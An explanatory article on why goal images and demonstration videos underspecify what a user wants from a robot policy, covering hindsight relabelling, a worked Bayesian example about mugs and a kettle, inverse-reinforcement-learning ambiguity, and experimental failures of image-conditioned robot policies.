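# How goal images and demonstration videos underspecify intent for robot foundation models

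## What does it mean to give a robot its task as a picture or a video?

A robot that can do many jobs needs a *task specification*, which is whatever determines the job it should do now. This is often a sentence, such as "put the cup on the shelf", but it can also be a photograph of how the scene should look afterwards or a video of someone doing the job. It can also be a score that a second model gives each of the robot's practice attempts, based on camera images. Visual specifications contain a lot of detail about positions, shapes and movements, but they do not indicate which details the person cares about.

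### Policies and how they learn

A *policy* is learned software that takes a task specification and what the robot senses, and determines what the robot does next. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) list the usual inputs as images from one or more cameras, an instruction, and readings of the robot's own body, such as joint angles. The output is a set of motor commands. Most recent policies for robot arms produce a short sequence of commands, which the robot carries out before the policy receives new sensor readings.

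It helps to write the specification separately from everything else the robot takes in:

π(a | observation, specification)

Here π is the policy, a is the action, and the bar means "given", so the policy assigns a probability to each possible action given the current observation and the specification. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same form, with the history of the current attempt in place of a single observation. It also proposes a first test for any such policy, which is to change the specification while keeping the conditions the same and see whether the behaviour changes as it should.

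The usual way to train a policy is *imitation learning*. People carry out tasks, mostly by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the images and the commands. Training then adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the commands those people chose. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains the policy on the robot's own attempts, rated by a number called the *reward*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task by a policy.

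A *robot foundation model* is a large policy trained on data from many tasks, and often many robots, so that people can direct it at new tasks without retraining. Many of these are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. Engineers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text that can answer questions about a picture, and training it further to output robot actions. The name dates from 2023, when Google introduced RT-2, which output its actions as text. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters, according to Kadam and Parsa. Language is still the default way to give a VLA its task. Kadam and Parsa's glossary defines a VLA as a model that takes its task in language, and they list pictures of the wanted scene among the later additions.

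### Three uses of visual specifications

The most direct way to use a picture is to give it to the policy as an input. A *goal image* shows how the scene should look at the end of the task, and the user (or, in an experiment, the researcher) supplies it before the rollout begins. *Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes language from the model altogether, so the goal image alone sets the task. In the demonstrations on AgiBot's project page (*Act2Goal*, 2026), the robot writes a word on a whiteboard from a picture of the word and arranges a dessert from a picture of the plate.

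Goal images can be inconvenient to get, because the scene has to reach the desired state once before anyone can photograph it. *RoboCat* (2023), which presents a manipulation model that takes goal images, assumes these images are already available and runs the robot only on tasks that people had already performed by remote control.

A *subgoal image* shows the scene a few seconds ahead, or at the end of the current step. A *world model*, which predicts future images of a scene, usually generates these while the robot works, and people rarely supply them. *π0.7* (2026), by Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, uses a world model this way.

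A *demonstration video* is a recording, made before the rollout, of a person or a robot doing the task. The policy's weights stay fixed while it uses the video, so the video has to convey the task without further training. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a company post of August 2026, describes a robot potting a plant, a task absent from its training, after receiving one first-person video. The robot started work 11 minutes after staff began recording. Some systems also receive a few words with the video, but the words need not identify the task. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (2026), a benchmark for learning by watching, the text is always "complete the task", so only the human video distinguishes one task from another.

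Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, also from August 2026, describes prompts of 3 to 12 seconds that look like videos but contain the demonstrator's actions as well as the sensor data. People record them with a pair of handheld grippers, or the robot records them during its own rollouts. A video of bare human hands has no action record, and the policy has to infer from the pixels both what the person was trying to do and how a gripper could do it. Generalist AI reports that its model can do this "in some cases".

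In the remaining use, images go to a model that judges the robot's attempt. A *visual reward model* takes camera images of the attempt and a task description from the user or developer, usually in words, and returns a score during or after the attempt. Developers mostly use these scores as the reward for reinforcement learning, because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (Lynch and Sermanet, 2020) notes that a developer in a complex setting must either fit task-specific instruments, such as a sensor on the drawer, or learn a reward from what the cameras see. A vision-language model can also judge finished work without training anything. *VISOR* (2026) uses one as a "test oracle", the component in software testing that decides whether a run passed. If the model that supplies the reward misjudges what matters, the policy may learn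 the wrong task even if it was never given its task as a picture.

### Hindsight relabelling

A policy that takes goal images needs a very large number of training examples in which a goal image accompanies the right actions. Almost nobody collects these by photographing goals. Researchers make them afterwards, from recordings they already have, by *hindsight relabelling*:

1. Record a run. This gives a series of images o₁, o₂, …, o_T and the action a_t that the robot took at each moment t.
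2. Call the last image, o_T, the goal.
3. For each earlier moment, make a training example whose input is the pair (o_t, o_T) and whose correct answer is a_t.
4. Adjust the policy to make the sum of log π(a_t | o_t, o_T) over the run as large as possible, which means making the recorded actions as probable as possible.

The procedure works because the recorded actions in every run led from its first image to its last, so they are a valid example of how to reach that last image. This is true even if the operator had a different goal or none at all, so no one needs to name the task.

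Lynch and Sermanet show how much labour this saves. Their operators "played" in a simulated scene, handling whatever objects were there without set tasks. The researchers cut the recording into windows of one to two seconds and used the last image of each as its goal. Adding language required human annotators, who watched clips and wrote the instruction that would take the robot from the first frame to the last. They annotated less than 1% of the data, and the robot learned most of its control from the goal images.

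Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, applied the same trick to 80,000 recordings labelled with typed instructions, replacing each instruction with the recording's final image. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) draws the goal at random from the later moments of a run, so one recording yields many examples. Zhou and colleagues let the robot relabel its own practice. After each short burst of movement, the system stores the current camera image as the goal of that burst, whether or not the robot came closer to the picture the user gave it, and then retrains a small part of the network. They report that success on difficult, unfamiliar tasks rose from 30% to 90% within minutes, with no reward and no annotator.

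Relabelling saves annotation work, but it also loses the annotator's judgment about which details matter. Suppose an operator opens a drawer and knocks a pen sideways on the way. An annotator who watches the clip writes "open the drawer", which leaves out the pen, the light from the window and the spot where the arm came to rest. The relabelled frame keeps all of them. No one states at any step which parts of the image the operator intended, and the training objective contains no term for this.

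A policy may still learn to ignore some of this detail. If lighting is unrelated to the actions in the recordings, training does not push the policy to react to it. But that depends on what happened to vary in the recordings. Also, in the data, a pen that moved because the arm hit it is as much a result of the actions as the open drawer.

Earlier versions of the method left more of this choice to people. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that Hindsight Experience Replay, the best-known of these, assumes a function that maps each state of the world to the goal that state achieves. An engineer who defines the goal as "the position of the block" has decided that nothing else counts. When the goal is a camera image, the function returns the whole image, and nobody has decided which parts of it count.

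### From goal states to video prompts

Generalist AI traces the idea of teaching robots by showing to the 1954 patent for the Unimate industrial arm, which covered teaching by guiding, and to MIT's Copy Demo of 1970, in which a robot looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy. *RoboCat* dates work on learning one policy for many goals to a 1993 paper by Leslie Kaelbling. Hindsight Experience Replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, made training such policies practical for tasks where reward is rare. As *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains, the method counts an attempt that missed its goal as a success at reaching the state where it ended. Early in training, random movement can reach these substitute goals, and they become harder as the policy improves. Around 2019 and 2020, researchers extended this relabelling from reinforcement learning to imitation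 learning.

Learning from a single demonstration developed over the same period. One-shot imitation work in 2017 trained a policy on pairs of runs of the same task, so that it learned how one run determines the right actions in another. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) traces the development from that work, through a 2018 method that learned from human videos, to the video-conditioned policies of 2024, of which Vid2Robot is the standard example.

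These systems mostly covered narrow families of tasks. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, date the change of scale to about 2022, when developers began to combine large, mixed collections of robot data to train general policies. By late 2026, several such models could be given a task as images or video. *Any2Act* (2026), which learned from 1.2 million real robot recordings, takes a single demonstration from a human video, a simulator or another robot, and *Entangle* (2026) uses human video to specify behaviour. Success is still partial. Generalist AI reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks with one demonstration each. Huang and colleagues point out that breadth also brings a new difficulty, because a model that has learned many behaviours may carry on with a familiar one when the demonstration shows something else.

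### Why use pictures, and what they leave open

People use pictures because language is vague about positions, shapes and motion. In Sundaresan and colleagues' example of setting a table, "Put the utensils, the napkin, and the plate on the table" doesn't specify where the fork goes relative to the plate, and a version with exact distances in centimetres is tedious to write. Ai and colleagues observe that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, and that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to describe. Generalist AI gives the example of pressing two Lego bricks together, a motion that is far easier to show than to put into words.

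Skild AI tried to measure the difference by training pairs of policies with the same data, computing budget and design, except that one took a language prompt and the other a demonstration video. With 1,000 hours of data, the language version scored 53% on familiar tasks and the video version 43%. With 100,000 hours, the video version scored 66% on tasks absent from training and the language version 9%. These are the company's own figures on private test tasks. The scores are averages over the separate steps of each task, and people stepped in after a failure so that the later steps could be scored, so the rate of finishing a whole task unaided would be lower. Even so, the wide gap on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the video supplied something the words did not.

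A picture or video can add detail and still leave the task unclear. Zhou and colleagues call visual goals "unambiguous", but Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) had already given reasons to doubt this in *Rearrangement*. They argue that the user has in mind a set of acceptable end states, and a goal image shows just one of them, from one camera. Objects outside the view could be anywhere, and a picture is a poor way to ask for one thing to be inside another.

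A specification is *underspecified* when it fits several different tasks and doesn't indicate which one the user wants. It is *overspecified* when it contains details the user does not care about, which the robot may treat as requirements. Sundaresan and colleagues describe language as underspecified and goal images as overspecified, but one picture can be both. Suppose a user wants the plates put away in the cupboard and gives the robot a photograph of a tidy kitchen counter, with the cupboard closed and a mug to one side. The photograph does not show where the plates are, but it shows the mug's handle pointing left, which doesn't matter to the user. A robot could match the photograph exactly by turning the mug and leaving the plates on a chair outside the frame.

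## Why does one picture fit many different tasks?

A user who wants the plates put away would accept many arrangements of the kitchen. The plates could be in any order in the cupboard, and a mug could stand anywhere. A goal image shows only one acceptable scene, and the robot has to guess the rest. The guess is hard because the same scene would also satisfy many other tasks, each with its own set of acceptable scenes.

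### One member of a set

In the rearrangement problem that Batra and colleagues define, a task designer can describe G, the set of goal states, with a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "plate 1 is on table 1". In a simulator, the designer knows all of G and uses it to score the robot, but the robot receives only the goal specification.

Even in a very simple kitchen, one photo fits many different tasks. If the kitchen has just ten possible scenes, there are 1,024 ways to choose which of them are acceptable. Half of these include the photographed scene, so the photo still leaves 512 candidate sets. People can usually tell what a photograph is for because nobody would want most of those sets, but recognizing this requires knowledge of kitchens and of other people that the image does not contain.

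*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) separates the missing information into parts. It describes a robot's goal with a reference state g, a query q that marks each coordinate of the state as relevant or irrelevant, and a threshold ε for each test. A state s counts as a success when

distance(s, g) ≤ ε, on every group of coordinates that q marks as relevant.

One of its tests accepts a cube at any angle, as long as its position is within 4 cm of the reference. Another accepts the cube anywhere on the table, as long as its angle is within about 20 degrees. A photograph shows g, or the visible part of it, but doesn't specify q or ε. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), an engineer supplied the equivalent of q by hand.

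*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) describes goal images more favourably, saying that a goal image turns an ambiguous instruction "into an explicit, geometric target". This is right about g, because a picture fixes the cup's position, which the instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" leaves open. But if the user would accept any position on the shelf, the picture replaces a loose description of G with a precise description of one of its members.

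A robot can't always avoid guessing by copying the photographed scene exactly, even though that scene is in G by definition. Reproducing the scene may be impractical. The photographed mug may be in the dishwasher, and returning the kettle to its photographed spot may mean carrying boiling water across the room for no reason. A robot can also match the photograph and still miss G, as it would if it left the plates on a chair outside the frame. The user may also care how the robot gets to the final scene, which a picture of that scene cannot show.

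### What a picture leaves open

A photograph of a table set for dinner might also show the user's phone beside a plate, and the robot has to decide which of these objects matter. Costinescu and Burschka (2025), in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge*, write that a household goal can fix a property's value, allow it a range, or leave it unconstrained. In their example, someone moves a mug from one table to another. The user might want the mug exactly half full and somewhere near its current spot, but not care where the table stands. A photo taken from above would show all three properties equally clearly.

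It can also be unclear whether the user wants the object shown or any object of its kind. A photo of a bed could be an instruction to go to that bed, to any bed, or to the spot where the photographer stood. Krantz, Lee and colleagues had to set a rule for this when they designed a test for simulated robots that navigate by photograph (*Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, 2022). Earlier versions of the test treated the camera's position as the goal and used photos taken from random positions, so a photo often showed a wall or a hallway that could have been anywhere. Under the new rule, which nothing in the photo indicates, the robot must reach the particular object shown, and stopping at another bed is a failure.

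Sentences that describe a finished scene have the same problem. *ETHER* (2023) notes that a robot that has picked up the blue ball has also picked up "a blue object" and "a ball", so hindsight relabelling goes wrong if it assumes that each state fulfils only one goal. A picture can also leave unclear whether a task applies to particular objects or whole categories. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports a policy that reversed its sorting of toy cars and plush toys when the goal image showed them in each other's bins, but the same image could specify a task for only those toys or for all cars and all plush toys.

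When a goal image shows a fork to the right of a plate, the task may be to put the fork at that exact point on the table, or just to the right of the plate, wherever the plate is. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses this example and argues that a robot has to reason about the whole range of successful outcomes when a goal image shows only one. Batra and colleagues give the example of a cup on a saucer, where the cup's position relative to the saucer may be what matters. They add that physical constraints often resolve this ambiguity. In a room with few objects, a cup a few millimetres above the table can only be on the saucer, and a key whose centre is in the right place in a lock can only be at one angle.

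How precisely a goal must be met depends on the object. Batra and colleagues observe that a book may be fine anywhere on a table, while a flower has to go into a narrow vase. Costinescu and Burschka note that washed cutlery only has to be in the right zone of the drawer, and that a cup counts as empty even if traces of water remain.

Hidden contents are a harder case, because copying the visible scene does not help. A photo of a kettle does not show whether there is water in it. Batra and colleagues made this point about objects that are out of view or inside other objects. They suggest giving the robot several images of the goal scene, from camera positions chosen to remove the ambiguity. They propose this for benchmark design and do not measure how often such ambiguity makes robots fail.

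In *FoAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm put a bitter melon on either the bottom or the middle layer of a locker. The melon is out of sight at the end in both cases, so the two tasks have the same goal image. A policy given only a written instruction succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, and the full system, given both the instruction and the image, succeeded in 14 of 20. *FoAM* reports no success rate for the policy given only the image, because that policy could not reliably do the intended task.

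They also tested a simulated two-armed robot, with 50 attempts per task. Here "pick the right yellow block" and "transfer the right yellow block" start from the same view, and both end with the block out of view. If two tasks share a starting view and a goal image, and no attempt can count as both, a policy with no other information cannot average more than 50% across the two, however much data it trains on. Across 40 block tasks, the image-only policy succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 81% for a nearly identical policy that also received the instruction. On 14 cabinet tasks, the instruction made little difference (52% against 55%). This pattern suggests that shared goal images caused much of the image-only policy's difficulty on the block tasks. However, the instruction also raised success from 28% to 49% on a mixed group of eight other tasks, so ambiguity may not account for the whole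 gain.

Other requirements concern how the robot does the task, which a picture of the final scene doesn't show. The user may want the robot to wipe the table before setting it, or to carry a full glass around the laptop instead of over it, but the finished table looks the same either way. A video records the order and the path, but it doesn't specify which movements the robot should copy. Force is also hard to see, since a lid looks much the same whether someone rested it on the jar or screwed it tight.

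A picture also captures a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the result has to last. A cupboard door that looks shut in the photo may swing open a minute later. The tests in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* follow a common convention of counting an attempt as successful if the scene meets the condition at any point, so a cube that slides through the target position and out again would pass. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but someone who asks a robot to shut a cupboard wants the door to stay shut.

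The user probably also wants the robot to leave most of the house alone. A week-old goal image may show a newspaper on the sofa that has since been recycled, and the user doesn't want it put back. Batra and colleagues propose that a robot should score zero if it fails a "do no harm" test, even when every target object is in place. The simplest version checks that no other object has moved. A designer could relax this for objects that are allowed to move, or limit the forces on them. But the designer has to know which changes the user would mind, and a goal image doesn't show that.

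### A mug, a kettle and ten scenes

A small calculation shows how much a photo can reveal about which features matter. A kitchen has a tray, a blue mug, a white mug and a kettle. One of the mugs is on the tray and the kettle is in one of five spots, so there are 2 × 5 = 10 scenes. The user's photo shows the blue mug on the tray and the kettle by the sink. Consider three hypotheses:

- A: it matters which mug is on the tray, and the kettle does not matter.
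- B: any mug will do, and the kettle does not matter.
- C: everything must match the photo.

Before it sees the photo, the robot has no information about which mug or which spot the user wants. We assume that every possibility is equally likely and that details the user does not care about vary at random. The *likelihood* of the photo under a hypothesis is the probability of getting exactly this photo if the hypothesis is true.

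| Hypothesis | Blue mug on the tray | Kettle by the sink | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, the user wants it | 1/5, chance | 1/10 |
| B | 1/2, chance | 1/5, chance | 1/10 |
| C | 1/2, the user wants it | 1/5, the user wants it | 1/10 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here the likelihoods are equal, so the probabilities don't change, and the photo gives no evidence about which features matter.

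The photo is equally likely under A and B, although a narrow task may seem to explain it better than a broad one. If the user definitely wants the blue mug, the photo has a likelihood of 1/5, twice the 1/10 under B. But A also covers the user who wants the white mug, for whom this photo is impossible, so the average over the two cases is 1/10.

Now the user takes a second photo, with the blue mug on the tray again and the kettle on the stove. Given the first photo, this one has a likelihood of 1/5 under A, because the mug is certain and only the kettle's spot is random. Its likelihood is 1/10 under B, because the mug is random too, and 0 under C. If the three hypotheses started out equally probable, their probabilities are now 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A third photo with the blue mug would raise A to 4/5, and one with the white mug would eliminate A.

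The second photo helps in this way only because something changed between the two. Two identical photos would give about 0.15, 0.08 and 0.77, which favours exact copying. But a user could also produce identical photos by pressing the shutter twice without touching anything. The assumption that unimportant details vary at random would then be false, so the 0.77 would not be evidence that the user wants an exact copy.

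### What the starting scene adds

The robot can usually see the room before it acts, and this changes the calculation. Suppose both mugs begin beside the tray, the kettle begins by the sink, and users change only what they need to. The user does the task once from this starting scene to make the goal image, which shows the blue mug on the tray and the kettle still by the sink.

Under A the likelihood is now 1/2, because the user wanted one of the two mugs and was certain to leave the kettle alone. Under B it is also 1/2, because the user picked up either mug. Under C it is still 1/10, because the kettle would have to be already in the spot where the user wanted it. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The unmoved kettle is good evidence against exact matching, but it does not distinguish A from B.

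A different starting scene could rule out B. If the white mug had been on the tray and the user had swapped it for the blue one, B would be impossible, because a user who would accept any mug would have had no reason to swap them. The probabilities would then be 0.83 for A and 0.17 for C.

All of this depends on users not moving objects they don't care about. Suppose the goal image shows the kettle in a new spot, and a user who does not care about the kettle has a 10% chance of knocking it into one of the other four spots at random. The likelihood is then 1/80 under A and under B, and 1/10 under C, so C has a probability of 0.8, and an accidental knock would make the kettle's position look like a requirement.

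Costinescu and Burschka deal with this by comparing the scene before and after a demonstration and asking the user about the differences. They argue that the final scene alone is not enough. When someone pours milk into a bowl, the carton also changes, but only as a means to the end, and the bowl may have shifted because the person accidentally touched it. In their worked example, the system needed ten questions to establish that the goal was a liquid container holding between 0.28 and 0.32 litres.

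*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses evidence from before the robot arrives. People have usually been acting in the room for a long time by then, so its state already reflects what they want. In the paper's main example, a user, Alice, sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is unbroken although Alice has been walking around the room, so she probably cares about it.

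Their algorithm considers all the histories that could have led to the present state, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

Here θ is a list of weights for how much Alice values each feature, such as broken vases or apples in the basket. The algorithm searches for the θ that makes the present state most probable. A feature that would look the same whatever Alice wanted gets little weight. The robot then adds these inferred preferences to the task it was given.

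The researchers tried this in a few small grid worlds. The robot avoided the vase, and it replaced the battery in a toy train that Alice had kept running. It also harvested apples without being told to, because a basket near the trees already held some. A simpler method, which penalised any difference from the starting state, also avoided the vase, but it broke the moving train to keep it in its original place. A robot that treats every detail of a scene as a requirement is likely to make the same kind of mistake.

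The algorithm failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, because finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. It avoided that vase once the researchers assumed that Alice could have started anywhere. The researchers also supplied the list of features and the rules by which the world changes, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced these with learned models and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state. That state came from a policy already optimal at the skill, so it was much clearer evidence than the state of a room someone lives in.

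Both kinds of reasoning suggest leaving the kettle alone, though they interpret its unchanged position differently. In the calculation, that position is a sign that the kettle does not matter to the task, while Shah and colleagues would take it as a sign that someone may like the kettle there. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes a similar point about a robot that could take a shortcut across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have been avoiding it, so the robot should too, even though the carpet has nothing to do with its task.

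### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell describe an ambiguity they call *degeneracy*, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of different rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, one of these is always a reward of zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. The counterpart for pictures is a G that contains every possible scene. It is consistent with any photo, and the robot satisfies it without doing anything.

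The problem remains even with perfect observation. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume an agent that favours better actions but sometimes takes others, and an observer who knows exactly how often it takes each action in each state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknowns and 30 known values. An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to, and behaviour in one environment is not enough to separate the two.

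Watching for longer in the same environment therefore does not help. But Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer also sees an agent pursue the same reward in a sufficiently different environment, only one reward fits, apart from an added constant that does not affect behaviour. Similarly, the second photo in the mug example helped to separate A from C only because the kettle had moved.

As with rewards, the ambiguity of a goal image starts to matter when the situation changes. Rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Similarly, the photographed scene satisfies A, B and C, but once the blue mug is in the dishwasher, the scene satisfies only some of them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly asks whether a mouse running towards a piece of cheese would still run if someone replaced the cheese with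 another piece.

The theorem concerns complete records of behaviour, so it does not apply directly to a goal image, which gives the robot only the visible part of one final scene. The ambiguity is likely to be worse with an image. Ng and Russell choose among the candidates by picking a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, but this method may not suit pictures. The nearest equivalent for a goal image is probably to choose the narrowest set that contains it, which is hypothesis C, and a robot that chose C would carry the kettle back to the sink.

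## What do robots get wrong when a person supplies the goal picture?

If a robot takes a goal photograph too literally, we would expect it to keep adjusting objects that are already close enough and to handle objects that have nothing to do with the job. Real robots have made both mistakes, but the cause is less clear, because robots also make them when a scene looks unfamiliar.

### How a policy takes in the picture

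The best-documented case is RT-Goal-Image, which Sundaresan and colleagues built in 2024 as a comparison for their sketch-reading policy, RT-Sketch. It is a modified version of RT-1, an earlier Google policy that takes typed instructions. At each moment, it works as follows:

1. The software stacks the goal photo with the robot's six latest camera frames.
2. An image network turns the stack into tokens, which are lists of numbers that summarise the pictures.
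3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the tokens to choose the next movement of the arm or the wheeled base, or to end the attempt.

The goal photo enters the network the same way as the camera frames, and nothing marks the objects the user wants moved. The policy must learn from its training runs which differences between the current frame and the goal call for action, but hindsight relabelling doesn't mark those differences either.

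### Retrying and wrong objects

Sundaresan and colleagues trained three policies on the same set of about 80,000 recordings of office and kitchen tasks. RT-1 received its goal as text, RT-Goal-Image as a photo, and RT-Sketch as a line drawing of the finished scene. They tested six skills on a real robot, with 15 scenarios per skill. For each scenario, they arranged the objects by hand for the goal photo, and an operator later reset the scene to its starting arrangement.

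The researchers counted the runs with *excessive retrying*, in which the robot kept grasping and placing objects to bring the scene closer to the goal, sometimes knocking objects off the table or undoing its progress. In the last test below, they repeated the "move near" scenarios with five to nine extra objects on the counter.

| Test | Text | Photo | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 0% | 33% | 6% |
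| Pick an object from a drawer | 0% | 20% | 13% |
| Open a drawer | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Close a drawer | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Knock an object over | 0% | 40% | 13% |
| Stand an object upright | 6% | 27% | 0% |
| Move near, with extra objects | not tested | 67% | 13% |

With 15 runs per test, 67% is 10 runs and 13% is two. The extra objects also raised the photo policy's average position error from 3.89 to 7.95 pixels, while the sketch policy's rose from 3.49 to 4.78. These position errors probably understate the harm from retrying. Each error is the distance between an object's centre in the goal photo and its centre in the best-matching frame of the run, so it doesn't increase if the robot later undoes its progress.

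In the cluttered scenes, the photo policy often kept picking up the wrong object and putting it down. In one run, it should have moved a blue bag of chips next to a cola can, but it picked up a blue Pepsi can. In another, it took a green chip bag when the task was to move a piece of fruit. In a third, it dropped the correct green can too early and went for the green chip bag.

The sketch policy had similar problems, but less often. In one run, it kept shifting a chip bag that was already well placed and left it at a worse angle. It sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place, for example by putting an orange where another object belonged. Sundaresan and colleagues suspect that the network that drew the training sketches sometimes added details that were not in the photo, which taught the policy to accept poor matches. With freehand drawings, the position error on "move near" was 7.21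 pixels, about twice the error with sketches traced over a photo. The policy also sometimes opened the wrong drawer or performed a different skill from its training.

### The can that stayed on its side

When the task was to stand a can or bottle upright, both visual policies tended to put it in the right place but leave it on its side. The photo policy had a lower average position error on this task than the text policy (4.18 pixels against 7.84). But the text policy did stand the cans up, though without regard to where they should go.

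The photo showed both the can's position and its orientation, but the policy matched only the position. Overspecification does not explain this failure, because a robot that tried to match every detail would have turned the can. Both visual policies succeeded at knocking cans over, so this particular skill may also have been hard to learn from pictures. Measuring the distance between two centres would miss the failure, because that distance does not depend on which way up a can is.

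### Pushing blocks to match a photo

*Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (Bui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a goal photo with pointing. The researchers trained a robot arm on 550 human demonstrations of three pushing tasks. One version of the policy received a photo of the finished scene. The other received two points that a person had clicked on the starting image, along with a label for the type of task. A human judge decided whether each trial succeeded.

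| Task | Objects | Photo | Points | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a spot | 1 | 60% | 85% | 20 |
| | 3 | 40% | 70% | 10 |
| | 5 | 30% | 50% | 10 |
| Push two blocks together | 2 | 60% | 70% | 20 |
| | 3 | 40% | 70% | 10 |
| | 5 | 40% | 70% | 10 |
| Separate a block from a cluster | 3 | 30% | 65% | 20 |
| | 6, in two clusters | 40% | 50% | 10 |

For each goal photo, a person first steered the robot through the task. Bui and colleagues suspect that this person sometimes bumped neighbouring blocks, and that the policy then treated the blocks' new positions as part of the goal. That would be a real case like that of the accidentally knocked kettle. They do not report how many photos showed bumped blocks, or whether the robot failed more often on those photos.

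The results fit this suspicion only partly. The photo policy failed in 8 of 20 trials even with a single block on the table and nothing else to bump. Going from one block to five lowered the photo policy's success rate by 30 percentage points and the point policy's by 35, so clutter did not hurt the photo policy more on that task. The suspicion fits better on the task of pushing two blocks together, where extra blocks lowered only the photo policy's success rate. The task label may also have helped the point policy, because a photo doesn't specify the type of push.

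Ten trials are too few to confidently distinguish a 40% success rate from a 70% one. Across all five cluttered settings, the photo policy succeeded in 19 of 50 trials and the point policy in 31 of 50. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the totals don't show what caused it.

### Misread intent or unfamiliar images?

These failures may occur because the policy treats details the user doesn't care about, such as a bumped block or the last few millimetres of a can's position, as requirements. Or the images may differ so much from those in training that the policy fails to recognise objects or choose sensible movements. Sundaresan and colleagues use both explanations. They attribute the photo policy's retrying to too much attention to pixel-level details, and its confusion in clutter to "distribution shift", a difference between training and test conditions.

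Their clutter test cannot show whether a policy is taking the goal photo literally or struggling with an unfamiliar input. They added the extra objects to the counter after aligning the scene with its reference image, which suggests that the goal photos did not show those objects. A policy that took such a photo literally would try to remove them. But the mismatch would also be unfamiliar, because relabelled goals come from the same run as the images they are paired with, and objects rarely disappear from a counter during a run.

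If the photos lacked the extra objects, so did the sketches, so leaving them out can't explain the sketch policy's advantage. More varied training may explain it, by making RT-Sketch less sensitive to small visual differences. RT-Sketch learned from a mixture of generated sketches, coloured sketches, edge-detected images and ordinary photos, while RT-Goal-Image learned from photos alone. In a test with five trials per skill, RT-Sketch was most precise when its goal was an edge-detected photo, which keeps far more detail than a line drawing. This suggests that detail in the goal was not harmful in itself, at least without clutter.

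The wrong-object runs look more like failures of recognition. The blue Pepsi can and the blue chip bag share a colour, and trying to match the photo exactly wouldn't particularly explain why a policy confused them. Policies also make such mistakes without a goal photo. *Distracted Robot* (2025) tested several manipulation policies in clutter, including π0, a VLA that is given its task in words. It found that robots often grasped the wrong object because of visual confusion, and in one case the robot repeatedly grasped and released a can without lifting it.

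Retrying in ordinary scenes is better evidence of misread intent. Based on the rates in the table, across the six skills without extra objects, the photo policy retried in about 20 of 90 runs and the text policy in about one of 90. Both policies learned from the same recordings and worked in the same scenes, so unfamiliar scenes cannot explain the difference. In the terms of *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, the threshold ε looks too small, meaning that the robot has the right object but tries to match the photo too closely.

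Hindsight relabelling may be part of the cause. It uses the final camera frame of each training run as the goal, so the policy may learn to stop when the camera image and the goal are identical. A real scene never matches a staged photo that closely, so the policy may keep going. If so, the two explanations overlap, because a near match is good enough for the user but unlike the end of any training run.

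The text policy also retried excessively in 40% of runs when Sundaresan and colleagues gave it ambiguous or unfamiliar instructions, such as "complete the rainbow". A policy may therefore retry whenever it cannot infer its task, whatever the reason.

The pushing study partly tests whether unfamiliar scenes explain the failures. Its training scenes contained up to three blocks when the task was to push one to a spot, and up to four when it was to push two together. Three-block scenes were therefore familiar, and the photo policy still succeeded in only 40% of trials. But the training recordings presumably also included some accidental bumps, so the policy had little reason to treat the movement of a neighbouring block as an accident.

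A more decisive experiment would keep the starting scene fixed and change only the photo. One photo would show the neighbouring block where it started, and the other would show it a few centimetres away. If the robot pushed the neighbour towards its new position more often when given the second photo, it would be treating that position as a requirement. If it made the same mistakes with both photos, the cause would more likely be errors in recognition or control. Running the text policy in the cluttered scenes would also show how much clutter hurts performance without a goal photo. Neither study reports these comparisons.

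### Do larger models make the same mistakes?

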